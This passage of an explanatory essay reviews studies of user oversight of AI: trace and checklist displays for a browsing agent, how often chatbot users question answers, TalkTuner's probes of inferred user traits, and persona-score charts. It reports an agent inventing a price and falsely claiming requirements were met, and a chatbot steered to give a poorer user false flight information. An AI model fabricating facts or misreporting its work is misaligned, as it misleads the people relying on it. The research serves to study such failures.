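Some AI systems, known as agents, carry out tasks as well as answering questions. An agent that compares prices online leaves a record of the pages it opened and the buttons it clicked, and its user has to use this record to judge whether the result is right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking, using an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

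One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six of them, the agent couldn't find a child's price and made one up. Three of the six participants noticed the made-up price, but none of them found the correct saving. Everyone had access to the record, but participants found such records long and repetitive.

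The second study tested three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, another was a short text with statements linked to screenshots, and the third was a checklist of what a correct result required and what the agent had assumed. When the result was wrong, people recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap.

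People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with a flowchart, because a sensible plan like "Search for the museum, open its website, read the prices, add them up" looks the same whether or not the agent misread one of the prices.

For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record, so that clicking on a requirement brought up the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four results with this display and four with the old one. Their accuracy was practically the same, with 37 of 48 cases right using the new display and 35 of 48 using the old. They found errors faster with the new display, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they wrongly accepted a result, their confidence was higher with the new display, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

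The checklist put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent reported meeting, even when the report was false. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence. The ticks would be more reliable if they came from a separate check of the website.

The list of assumptions is more promising. On the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people in the first study noticed, one after a prompt from the system and the other by happening to watch at the right moment. If a list had stated the assumption, anyone could have checked it quickly, since people know where they live. If an agent prices the bookkeeper's move on the assumption that she will sell her furniture, she can likewise see that the assumption is wrong without any technical skill. Participants in the later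 studies liked the lists, and some used them to find errors, but the studies were too small to measure how much the lists helped.

### How often users check without being asked

People in experiments check answers because a researcher has asked them to. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied ordinary chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to release. A language model labelled users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained something to check. In 28.7% of the replies, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, and in the rest they carried on without visibly questioning it.

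Users who had accepted one answer questioned the next one less often. They asked for support 8.2% of the time and disputed the answer 10.1% of the time. Much of the questioning came from a minority of conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five answers to check, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. The average user may therefore use a probing tool much less often than the enthusiasts who ask for one.

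These figures can't be used to measure how often people verified answers. They leave out users who looked something up elsewhere, and the last answer in each conversation, because nobody replied to it. They also include users who already knew the right answer and corrected the chatbot.

Users also had little to check answers against. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some platforms' records may lack links that users saw, and the software sometimes detected appeals to authority where there were none. Even so, chatbots seem to have mentioned evidence far more often than they linked to it. Biswas and Lin also cite work showing that citations can raise trust even when the source only weakly supports the claim, so linked sources need to support the claims well.

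The ratio of disputes to acceptances was 28% higher for answers with a visible reasoning trace than for other answers, after adjusting for topic, model and answer length. Perhaps the traces gave people something to object to. But users may also have asked reasoning models harder questions, which those models got wrong more often. The records don't show whether the objections were correct.

### Who needs which display

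Before each answer in the exam experiment, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it given time, or couldn't solve the problem. Their judgments were correct this often:

| Shown with the answer | Knew the solution | Might solve it | Couldn't solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
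| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who knew the solution did best with the answer alone and worst with the arguments for and against. They could compare R1's answer with their own, and invented objections may only have made them doubt themselves. Few people can have known the solutions to such hard problems, so the figures for this group are especially uncertain. People who might have solved the problem did best with both sides, with the raw trace and the one-sided explanation close behind. Those who couldn't solve it did about equally well with the raw trace, the summary and both sides, and worse with the one-sided explanation.

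A display that suits one reader can hinder another, and a chatbot usually has no information about which kind of reader is using it. This is a reason to let people open the reasoning when they want it. An accountant checking a tax calculation may need only the result, while a client who half remembers the rules may benefit from seeing the arguments against it.

The best choice also depends on how often the model is wrong. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, but chatbots are right much more often on most of the questions people ask them. Suppose a chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. If the company replaced the raw trace with arguments for and against, people would accept 7 fewer wrong answers but reject 66 more right ones. This would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did more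 than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which may be true for a question about a drug dose but hardly for one in a pub quiz. Acceptance rates would probably change as people learned how reliable the chatbot was.

For the bookkeeper, this favours different displays for different parts of the advice. Sources are the best-supported choice for facts such as rents in the new city, because she can check the facts there without trusting the chatbot. For calculating her costs, a plain trace is better than an elaborate plan, as long as the steps are few and simple. If an agent did the research, she should at least see what it assumed about her.

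Whether she should move at all is a harder question, because she can't look up the answer. Showing her arguments for and against is the most promising option, since it at least doesn't push her towards the chatbot's recommendation as a one-sided explanation does. She can get these arguments without a new tool by asking the chatbot to make the best case against its own advice. But the evidence for this approach comes from exam problems with known solutions, and even on those, people accepted 47% of the wrong answers.

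## TalkTuner: showing users what a chatbot infers about them

When the bookkeeper asks whether to take the job, the chatbot's answer may depend on details it has inferred about her, such as her age or wealth, and its reasoning trace may not mention them. TalkTuner, a prototype that Harvard researchers built in 2024, measures these inferences inside the network and displays them beside the chat.

Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) introduced the idea in *The System Model and the User Model*, arguing that chatbots need instruments for the same reason cars need fuel gauges. They guessed that a language model contains a "user model", a representation of the person it is talking to, and a "system model", a representation of its own behaviour. Their best example was in Portuguese, where a speaker usually has to choose a gender for the person addressed. ChatGPT used masculine forms for one user, even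 while helping her choose clothes for a formal event, and switched to feminine forms when she mentioned a dress. A 53-year-old in London would want to know if a chatbot was giving her advice suited to a teenager in Cleveland.

Viégas and Wattenberg had run no user studies and had not yet found a user model in any large system. A year later, they and their colleagues looked for one and tested a display of it on users, work they describe in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

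### Reading an attribute from the activations

The researchers used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta whose activations they could record. They chose four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Because they had no real chats labelled with these attributes, they used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to generate 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction was to make the user a man and have the conversation reflect his gender. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text. Its guesses matched the labels for 88% of the conversations generated for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. It couldn't judge education unless the user stated it. The researchers excluded non-binary users because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

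To read a user's age, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and records the activations at its last word. In each layer of this model, that is a list of 5,120 numbers. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x₅₁₂₀θ₅₁₂₀)

where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

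The x values are the activations and the θ values are the probe's weights. Training adjusts only these weights, not the language model, until p is close to 1 for conversations with the attribute and close to 0 for the rest. Each category has its own probe, so one separates older adults from everyone else and another does the same for children.

Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, and the probe for lower socioeconomic status had weights 1.5 and −1. The total would be 3 − 1 = 2, and σ(2) is 0.88, so the dashboard would show "lower: 88%".

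On invented conversations held back from training, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the attribute. Asking the chatbot directly worked much worse. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations and answered correctly in 10%. In one case, the middle layers pointed to the right gender, but the last two layers replaced it with a refusal.

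### Changing the estimate

TalkTuner also lets people alter the estimate and see whether the answer changes. To do this, the software adds a vector, which is another list of numbers, to the activations while the chatbot writes its reply:

x′ = x + Nv

Here v is a direction such as "towards upper status", and N sets how far to push. Chen and colleagues found that the weights of a second set of probes, the control probes, work better as v than the weights of the probe that reads the attribute. They trained the control probes on activations from the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence.

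The researchers compared the two sets of probes on 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. For each question, they steered the model to write one answer for each of two contrasting groups, then asked GPT-4 to match the answers to the groups. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions with the control probes and 80% to 93% with the reading probes, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The control probes were slightly less accurate than the reading probes at identifying user attributes, at 91% to 96%.

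The dashboard's buttons therefore adjust a different measurement from the one it displays. In the two-number example, suppose the control vector for upper status is (0, 1) and N is 2. The activations change from (2, 1) to (2, 3), and the reading for lower status falls from 88% to 50%. A push of the same size along the reading probe's own weights would have lowered it to 17%. When a user fixes an attribute, TalkTuner shows it as 100% or 0% certain, but a fresh reading might give a different number.

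This matters if a user concludes that the 88% on her screen caused the original advice, but not much if she only wants to see whether the advice changes. The method also assumes that the network represents the attributes independently. If lowering the model's estimate of her status also lowers its estimate of her education, she can't tell which change shortened her answer.

### What people found by experimenting

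At the start of a chat, the dashboard lists every attribute as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, it shows the most likely category for each attribute, with a percentage. Users can set an attribute by clicking an arrow beside it, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner, 11 women and 8 men. All had at least a college degree, nine had doctorates, and 16 were students or researchers. They asked for advice on an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a holiday itinerary and an exercise plan. They used three interfaces: an ordinary chat, a chat that showed what the chatbot inferred about them, and a chat that also let them change those inferences.

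Nearly half of the participants found biased answers. One man asked the chatbot to plan a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then moved its estimate of his socioeconomic status towards "low", and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days. Three people got longer or more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One woman asked why the chatbot hadn't suggested hiking when it classified her as a woman.

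Each of these is a single comparison, so a trip could be two days shorter by chance. The researchers' own tests are stronger evidence because they removed randomness by having the chatbot always pick the most likely next word. When they steered its model of the user towards low status, it stated that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before. This is worse than recommending something cheaper, because it gives the poorer traveller false information. In another test, the more strongly they steered towards high status, the more expensive the cars and New York apartments it recommended.

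Participants didn't always object to bias. The man with the shortened trip had also received suggestions for dresses, and would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men. The dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman, and he could correct it with a click. Five participants compared the controls with writing prompts and said they preferred clicking because it was simpler.

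### How often the readings were right

The readings were less accurate in real chats than in invented ones. After six turns of a real chat, they were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check that reading.

Even 78% is less impressive than it sounds, because the participants were so alike. All had been to college, and 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 34. If the other two were under 65, a display that labeled everybody an adult woman with a college education would have been right about 86% of the time. The study therefore can't show how well the readings distinguish between people in general. A better test used comments by 3,044 Reddit users whose gender was known. Without further training, the gender probe was 85% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

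Across all turns, the readings were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Six women had chats of more than four turns, and the dashboard labelled three of them as men. One had asked about camping, one had said she didn't own any dresses, and one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that six people are too few to establish a pattern. If the pattern is real, women would have to correct the dashboard more often than men before getting advice meant for them.

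### Whether the display shows what the network uses

The invented users were supposed to reveal their attributes, so a probe may be accurate simply because those attributes were obvious from the users' words. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training a simple classifier on the words and letter sequences of the same conversations, without a language model.

| Accuracy on invented conversations | Age | Gender | Education | Status |
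|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Wording alone | 98% | 92% | 97% | 96% |

A classifier given only the wording did about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. It relied partly on the style of the model that wrote the conversations, since its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% when Garg trained it on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on LLaMa2Chat's. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that the network has a user model. A dashboard that analysed only the user's messages might have looked just as convincing.

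The steering tests are better evidence, because steering along a direction unrelated to the user's status would be unlikely to make the chatbot recommend more expensive cars. But they show only that steering strongly along the tested direction can change an answer, so the network may not rely on that direction when it answers without steering.

Later research makes it more plausible that chatbots form an internal model of the user. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, criticised TalkTuner's training data for mixing users' attributes with stereotypes. They trained their own probes only on short introductions, in which users either stated an attribute, such as being 16, or gave no personal details. They applied these probes to conversations about stereotyped foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits. In all three models they tested, these topics shifted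 the probes' readings towards the group stereotypically associated with them, especially for gender and race. The probes couldn't have learned those associations from the introductions, so the associations probably came from the models.

For some groups, the model followed the stereotype even when it contradicted the identity the user had stated. In one example, a user said he was a man and talked about clothing design, and the model treated him as a woman. Neplenbroek and colleagues countered this by steering the model's activations towards the stated identity.

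*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing that such signals affect ordinary answers. It found an internal signal whose size correlated with how much a model tailored its recommendations to cues such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa. Suppressing the signal reduced the tailoring at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. A dashboard built on a signal like this would give better evidence of what influenced the advice.

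### What it is like to see the guesses

Five of TalkTuner's 19 users were uncomfortable that a chatbot was inferring their demographics, and six said that seeing the guesses could be uncomfortable, particularly when they were wrong. One said a poor person might not enjoy having to set their own status to "low". Viégas and Wattenberg had foreseen this problem, noting that some developers would find a programming assistant's estimate of their skill insulting even if it was accurate. They suggested asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind.

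Hiding the readings would spare people's feelings but wouldn't change the chatbot's advice. One woman said that if the user model was always there, she would rather see and adjust it than have it be "invisible". It might be a sensible compromise to hide sensitive readings until the user opens them. But people who don't suspect that the chatbot has guessed anything about them have little reason to look, and several participants were surprised to learn that it had.

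### The privacy of inferred attributes

Seven participants worried about privacy, and some feared that companies would use the readings for targeted advertising. The concern is reasonable, because a probe that shows the bookkeeper that she seems to be short of money would show an advertiser the same thing. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways for people to interact with the internals of neural networks, also warns of this use.

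However, removing the dashboard wouldn't make users safer from profiling, because a company that runs a chatbot can already train probes on its activations and keep the results to itself. Training one of TalkTuner's probes took about three minutes on a single processor. Users would also have less chance of noticing the profiling. One participant said that without the dashboard, you wouldn't know how much the chatbot had worked out about you.

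A display also adds some risks. Someone looking over the user's shoulder could read the guesses, and a company that stores them turns a temporary state of the network into a lasting profile. The company could avoid the second risk by deleting each reading after showing it. If it keeps the readings, Huang and colleagues recommend that users have the rights to see, correct, delete and move them. They give the example of an assistant that keeps recommending low-salt recipes because the user once mentioned a symptom in passing. A user who saw "chronic illness" on a dashboard could correct it, but if the stored readings leaked, that label would do much more damage than "adult" or "college".

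Steering can sometimes protect privacy. If the bookkeeper types that she is 58 to get suitable advice, her age becomes part of the chat history, which the company may keep and use for training. If she sets her age on the dashboard instead, the software changes the model's activations but not the chat text. This helps only if the company doesn't log the setting.

### Trust in a chatbot that guesses correctly

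Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when it guessed their attributes correctly, and discovering stereotyped answers often reduced their trust. Chen and colleagues describe this as users calibrating their trust.

That is true only in a limited sense. If the dashboard labels the bookkeeper as a teenager, she has good reason to doubt the chatbot's advice about her pension. If it correctly labels her as a middle-aged woman with a college education, she learns that the advice is probably meant for someone like her, but not whether the chatbot has the new city's rents right. A correct label may simply reassure her, so the label is most useful when it is wrong and shows her that the advice may be meant for somebody else.

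The study didn't measure whether anyone relied on the advice more appropriately. Participants asked for outfits and itineraries, which have no correct answers, and the chatbot's replies contained no planted errors. People were significantly more willing to use the chatbot with the dashboard than without it, and rated their wish to see the readings at 6.11 out of 7. These ratings show that people wanted the tool, but similar ratings in earlier experiments were a poor guide to whether a display helped anyone catch mistakes.

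### A live display of the chatbot's own traits

A larger study tested a display of the system model, the other half of the original proposal. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) measured six traits in the activations of a small Llama model, including empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what they want to hear). The design builds on *Neural Transparency* (2025), which displays persona scores to people who make their own chatbots.

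In the new study, 246 people chatted with a chatbot for ten minutes and then rated its traits. One group saw no chart of the chatbot's measured traits, another saw a chart calculated once from its starting instructions, and a third saw a chart that changed with every message. Ratings from the two groups with charts were modestly closer to the measured traits than ratings from the group without one, by about a third of the typical spread between people. The group with the changing chart was more accurate than the group with the fixed chart by a similar margin.

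Over the study, people without a chart became more confident that they could predict the chatbot, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, and trusted it more, by 0.27 points. People with charts showed no such increase. This result is more encouraging because, if it holds up, displaying internal readings can sometimes prevent false reassurance.

But accuracy here meant agreement with the scores that the charts displayed. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation and couldn't just copy one reading, but anyone who watched the live chart had a good idea of the right answer. One man, who had asked for advice on making friends, ignored the chart, read the replies and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. His rating counts as a large error because the chatbot's measured empathy was below zero in every turn, even though the replies read as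 supportive.

Who was right depends on what the score detects. Karny and colleagues argue that activations can reveal a tendency, such as a decision to flatter the user, before it shows in the text. Their scores closely matched the strength of instructions written to produce each trait at ten different levels. This shows that the scores track the chatbot's instructions, but not that they are more accurate about a particular reply than the person reading it. A user who trusted a chart over her own reading of a cold or flattering answer could end up worse off.

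### Whether any product shows internal readings

As of late 2026, no widely used chatbot appears to show ordinary people readings from inside the network. In a November 2026 review, Huang and colleagues list 11 interfaces for inspecting or changing a model's internals and class only three as for lay users. These are TalkTuner and the two trait displays, *Neural Transparency* and its live successor, all research prototypes. The rest are mainly for researchers and auditors. They didn't set out to survey commercial chatbots, so they could have missed a minor product, but a display in a major one would have been hard to overlook.

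TalkTuner remains a prototype. Viégas and Wattenberg were still making the case for dashboards in *Dashboards for AI* (2025). The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a Harvard research centre, reported that the two researchers wanted to test how TalkTuner empowers users.

The closest equivalent in ordinary products is a memory feature, which Ziems and colleagues mention among the ways users can tailor a chatbot. A memory is a stored piece of text, such as "has an elderly mother", that the chatbot can use in later chats. The bookkeeper may be able to read and delete it, but the chatbot may have inferred things about her from the current conversation even if her memory page is empty.

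Computing power is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a user dashboard, because a probe reading takes little more than multiplication and addition. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes into safety monitors for developers. These monitors can often detect high-stakes or deceptive exchanges earlier and more efficiently than software that reads the text. A dashboard would show probe readings to users instead.

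Controls might reach the public before readings do. *Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward et al., 2025) tested a chatbot for planning everyday activities, such as eating out, with 14 people. In one version, users moved a slider to steer the model's activations between "budget" and "luxury". The results suggest that steering can match people's preferences better than prompts alone. Another version had no slider and adjusted the steering in the background according to the tone of the user's replies, which may be convenient but hides one more influence on the answer.

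Without a dashboard, the bookkeeper can still give different ages in new chats. This shows her how the chatbot responds to an age she states, but not what age it infers when she doesn't give one. She also has to think of testing her age herself, whereas a dashboard that wrongly labelled her a teenager would have given her the idea.

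## Persona scores for home-made chatbots: a display that raised trust

Some companies let people make their own chatbots by writing instructions, such as "be warm and supportive", that apply to every conversation. One of them, Character.AI, has reported over 20 million monthly users. Instructions can have unintended effects. For example, "be supportive" may produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea. *Neural Transparency*, a study by Sheer Karny, Anthony Baez and Pat Pataranutaporn of the MIT Media Lab, tested a chart that shows a chatbot's predicted personality before the conversation starts.

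### From activations to a score

The chart shows persona scores, which estimate how strongly a set of instructions brings out a trait. The researchers chose eight pairs of opposite traits, including empathetic and unempathetic, sycophantic and honest, and hallucinatory (prone to inventing facts) and truthful. They computed the scores from the activations of a small Llama model using little more than subtraction, whereas TalkTuner needed trained linear probes.

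To find the direction for empathy, the researchers had another model write five instructions asking for compassion, five asking for detachment, and 40 situations, such as a friend losing a job. The Llama model responded to every situation under every instruction, which produced 400 answers. A third model rated the answers, and the researchers discarded those that didn't show the intended trait. They then averaged the activations for the rest:

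trait direction = average for compassionate answers − average for detached answers

Suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 6) and (2, 2). The direction for empathy would be (3, 4). When a user writes new instructions, the software takes the activations a at the end of the text and measures how far they extend along the direction b:

score = (a · b) ÷ ‖b‖

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in a and b and adding the results, and ‖b‖ is the length of b = (3, 4), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the activations a are (3, 1), the score is (3 × 3 + 1 × 4) ÷ 5 = 13 ÷ 5 = 2.6.

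The software divides this score by the highest one the researchers obtained from instructions written to be as empathetic as possible, and shows the user the result as a percentage. If the highest score was 5.2, the chart shows "empathetic: 50%". This doesn't mean that half of the chatbot's replies will be empathetic. The researchers noticed that shorter instructions produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so a user might raise the percentage just by deleting words.

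### What people did with the chart

Eighty Americans wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support through difficult times. They predicted, on a scale from 0 to 10, where it would fall between the two ends of each trait. Then 42 of them saw the chart, and 38 saw only a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone had ten minutes to chat and could revise the instructions.

People's predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits, counting the two ends of each pair separately. (The researchers left out the sixteenth, "toxic", because no chatbot scored above zero on it.) People expected the chatbots to score higher on empathy, encouragement, honesty and humour than they did, and lower on sycophancy and seriousness. Their predictions still correlated with the scores on all 15 traits, with a correlation of 0.68 for empathy.

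| Average | Without chart | With chart | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of the instructions | 1.58 | 1.64 | 0.783 |
| Messages in the chat | 9.13 | 8.19 | 0.452 |
| Got the character they wanted (out of 7) | 5.97 | 6.21 | 0.315 |
| Trust after the chat (out of 7) | 5.13 | 5.60 | 0.042 |

The finished chatbots also had similar persona scores in both groups, so the chart didn't lead people to build chatbots that were better by its own measure. They still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05.

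### Whether the trust was misplaced

The researchers conclude that the chart significantly increased trust, but the evidence is weak. Participants had also rated their trust before the chart appeared, and those about to see it were already somewhat more trusting, though that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.193). Trust then changed by similar amounts in both groups (p = 0.437). Of the seven questionnaire comparisons, only trust after the chat had a p-value below 0.05. If the chart had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 30% chance of at least one such result. In Karny and colleagues' larger follow-up, trust rose only among people who had no chart.

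The study therefore doesn't establish that the chart falsely reassured anyone. It is still troubling that trust didn't fall. On average, the chatbots scored lower on honesty and higher on sycophancy than people had predicted, which gave anyone who believed the chart a reason to trust the chatbot less or rewrite its instructions. But people who saw the chart didn't trust their chatbots less than the other group did, or rewrite the instructions more. The scores also showed no toxicity, which could have justified some reassurance if the scores were right.

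The researchers interpret the higher trust more favourably. They argue that the chart gave people trust in the process without an inflated sense of control, because people with the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. That is some evidence against overconfidence. But people who trust a chatbot more without feeling better able to predict it may simply find the chart comforting.

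A chart can also become outdated during a conversation. In the follow-up, participant P146 saw a fixed chart that scored the chatbot as mildly empathetic, but found it "incredibly robotic and uncaring". After P146 asked about retirement savings, the chatbot's measured empathy dropped well below zero and stayed there. P146 ignored the chart and judged the chatbot by its replies. Another participant used the fixed chart as a guide, and their ratings after the chat were almost the same as their predictions before it.

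### Whether the scores predict behaviour

To check the scores, the researchers had a model write 25 new sets of instructions for each trait, with the trait requested at levels from 1 to 5. They then measured how closely the scores followed the requested levels using R², the share of the variation in the scores that the requested level accounts for. An R² of 1 would be a perfect fit.

| Trait | R² |
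|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

The fit was good for empathy and toxicity but poor for hallucination, which is one of the traits users most need to know about. The researchers suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on demand. They also chose to read the network layer that gave the best average fit, apparently on these same instructions, so the figures may somewhat overstate the fit.

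As with those in the follow-up, a good fit shows only that the scores track the instructions. A chatbot told to be as truthful as possible could score very well on truthfulness and still invent facts, because the instruction gives it no knowledge. The researchers didn't compare the scores with how participants' chatbots later behaved. They could have, since they had saved every conversation and had already used a model to rate answers when they built the trait directions.

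The finding about the 11 traits therefore shows that people misjudged the scores, but not necessarily that they misjudged their chatbots. Part of the gap may also come from the scales. Someone who rates a chatbot 9 out of 10 for empathy probably means it will be very kind, not that it will come close to the most empathetic instructions a model could write. The researchers acknowledge that converting coarse ratings into scores may have made people's predictions look more extreme than they were.

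One participant's experience suggests the scores can be informative. The participant had asked for honesty, the chart indicated that honesty wasn't a priority, and the chatbot then gave them false information. A single case can't show how often such warnings are right, or how often a chatbot with a reassuring chart gives false information.

The follow-up dropped hallucination from the traits it scored. It compared its scores with the instructions and also simulated conversations with messages designed to provoke each trait. For an ordinary assistant, messages meant to provoke empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages meant to provoke sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. Someone would have to read the replies to tell whether the messages failed to make the chatbot sycophantic or the score failed to detect it.

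The wording that defines a trait can matter too. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) used the same kind of subtraction to build directions for a model's sense of being tested. Directions from differently worded prompts were about 68 degrees apart.

### The case for the tool

The researchers' best argument is that a warning at the design stage could reach people before they become attached to the chatbot. People usually discover a chatbot's faults by talking to it, and sycophancy is pleasant enough that they may not recognise it as a fault. In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the study, Pataranutaporn describes the chart as "something like a brain scan for AI" and hopes that such displays will become as common as nutrition labels.

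He also accepts that "transparency alone is not enough", since the chart didn't change what people built. It may have had little chance to, because most reasonable instructions for an emotional-support chatbot produce something acceptable, and people had only one short session to learn to use an unfamiliar chart. The researchers propose harder tasks, such as repairing a chatbot with a dangerous trait, and prompts that make people stop and think about the chart.

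A nutrition label is useful because someone has measured the food and a laboratory can check the manufacturer's figures, but users can't check a persona score without access to the model's activations. Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make its product look safer by displaying a lower sycophancy score than it measured. They also say that transparency supports informed consent, but that depends on the information being true.

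### What a fairer test would measure

The first step would be to test whether the scores predict behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested a related reading, which measures how far a model has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant. The researchers gave models various roles, took the reading during the first exchange, and then asked harmful questions. The reading's correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual role, but those playing the demon gave more harmful answers. Such readings are informative, but too imprecise for a user to rely on one alone.

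The test should also measure what chatbots do, not just their tone. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built trait directions in much the same way and steered a model along them while it played games about money. When they steered it towards forgiveness in a game where the other player had betrayed it, another model rated its answers as more forgiving, but its choices became less forgiving. It talked about rebuilding confidence while sending small, cautious amounts. For a support chatbot, an equivalent test would describe a plainly bad plan, such as lending one's savings to a new acquaintance, and count how often the chatbot objects, failing any reply that endorses the plan, even a warm one.

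A user test could then give people chatbots with known faults and show them the real chart, a chart from a different chatbot, or no chart. The mismatched chart would serve the same purpose as the empty explanations in the diet-app experiment. Suppose people without a chart rate their trust at 5 out of 7 for both sound and sycophantic chatbots. If the real chart works, they might rate the sound ones 5.5 and the sycophantic ones 3.5. With equal numbers of each, average trust would fall to 4.5 even though people's judgement had improved. If a mismatched chart raised both ratings to 5.5, average trust would rise without any improvement in judgement. The study compared only average trust, so it can't show whether the chart improved people's judgement.

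Advocates of agentic interpretability would judge understanding by how well people predict a model's behaviour, and researchers could test the chart the same way. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used this measure to test a model's written explanations with 28 students.

### ELIA: technical analyses in plain language

A chart of eight traits is simple because it leaves out nearly everything that happens inside the network. ELIA, a web application described in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026), instead presents detailed technical analyses, which a second model explains in words. For the paper's example prompt, "The capital of France is", one page highlights "France" as the most influential word. Another shows that, among 120 kinds of task, the network's activations closely match those for naming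 capitals. A third traces how information passes through the network's layers, from features linked to grammar to features linked to geography.

The written explanations could be wrong, so ELIA splits them into separate claims and checks each against the data behind the picture. Across ten types of explanation, 628 of 667 claims passed, or 94%. Ordinary code checks the numerical claims, but for vaguer ones, such as what the early layers do, the model that wrote the explanation also judges whether it is plausible. Fixed rules make it harder for the model to approve its own mistakes, though an independent judge would be more convincing. These checks show only whether the text matches the analysis. Eidt and Feldhus have better evidence that the analysis matches the network, since disabling the features that ELIA had traced changed the model's output much more than disabling random ones.

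Eighteen computer science undergraduates tried ELIA, rated its three pages for clarity, ease of use and plausibility, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Language-model novices got 95% right and experts 100%, and the correlation between experience and score was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the explanations helped close the gap between novices and experts.

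The study can't show that, because it had no comparison group that used ELIA without the explanations. Perhaps the questions were easy. Novices and experts differed by less than half a question out of nine, so experience appeared to make little difference. But with only 18 people, a correlation would have to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a real advantage for experts. Participants also often relied on the researcher in the room for context, help that someone using ELIA at home wouldn't have.

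The ratings are still useful to designers. Participants found an interactive map of tasks very clear, but the highlighted words confused them and too much detail at once overwhelmed them. However, their plausibility ratings don't show whether the explanations were faithful, and computer science students aren't typical chatbot users. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) tested how well people understand explanations of credit decisions, using a more suitable group. Of its 316 participants, 71% reported at most some knowledge of AI.

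ELIA's questions also tested whether people understood the display, not whether it helped them catch a wrong answer. The bookkeeper might learn that "salary" was the most influential word in her message and that the network had matched her question to a familiar kind of task. She would then know a little more about how the chatbot produced its advice, but she would still have to find out for herself whether the salary was enough to live on in the new city.

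## Hidden reasoning at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: misuse, copying and secrecy

Researchers had to work out what a network's activations meant before they could build persona charts and ELIA's maps. A reasoning trace is already in words, so a company only has to decide whether to show it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withhold the raw trace and offer at most a summary.

### How the raw trace disappeared

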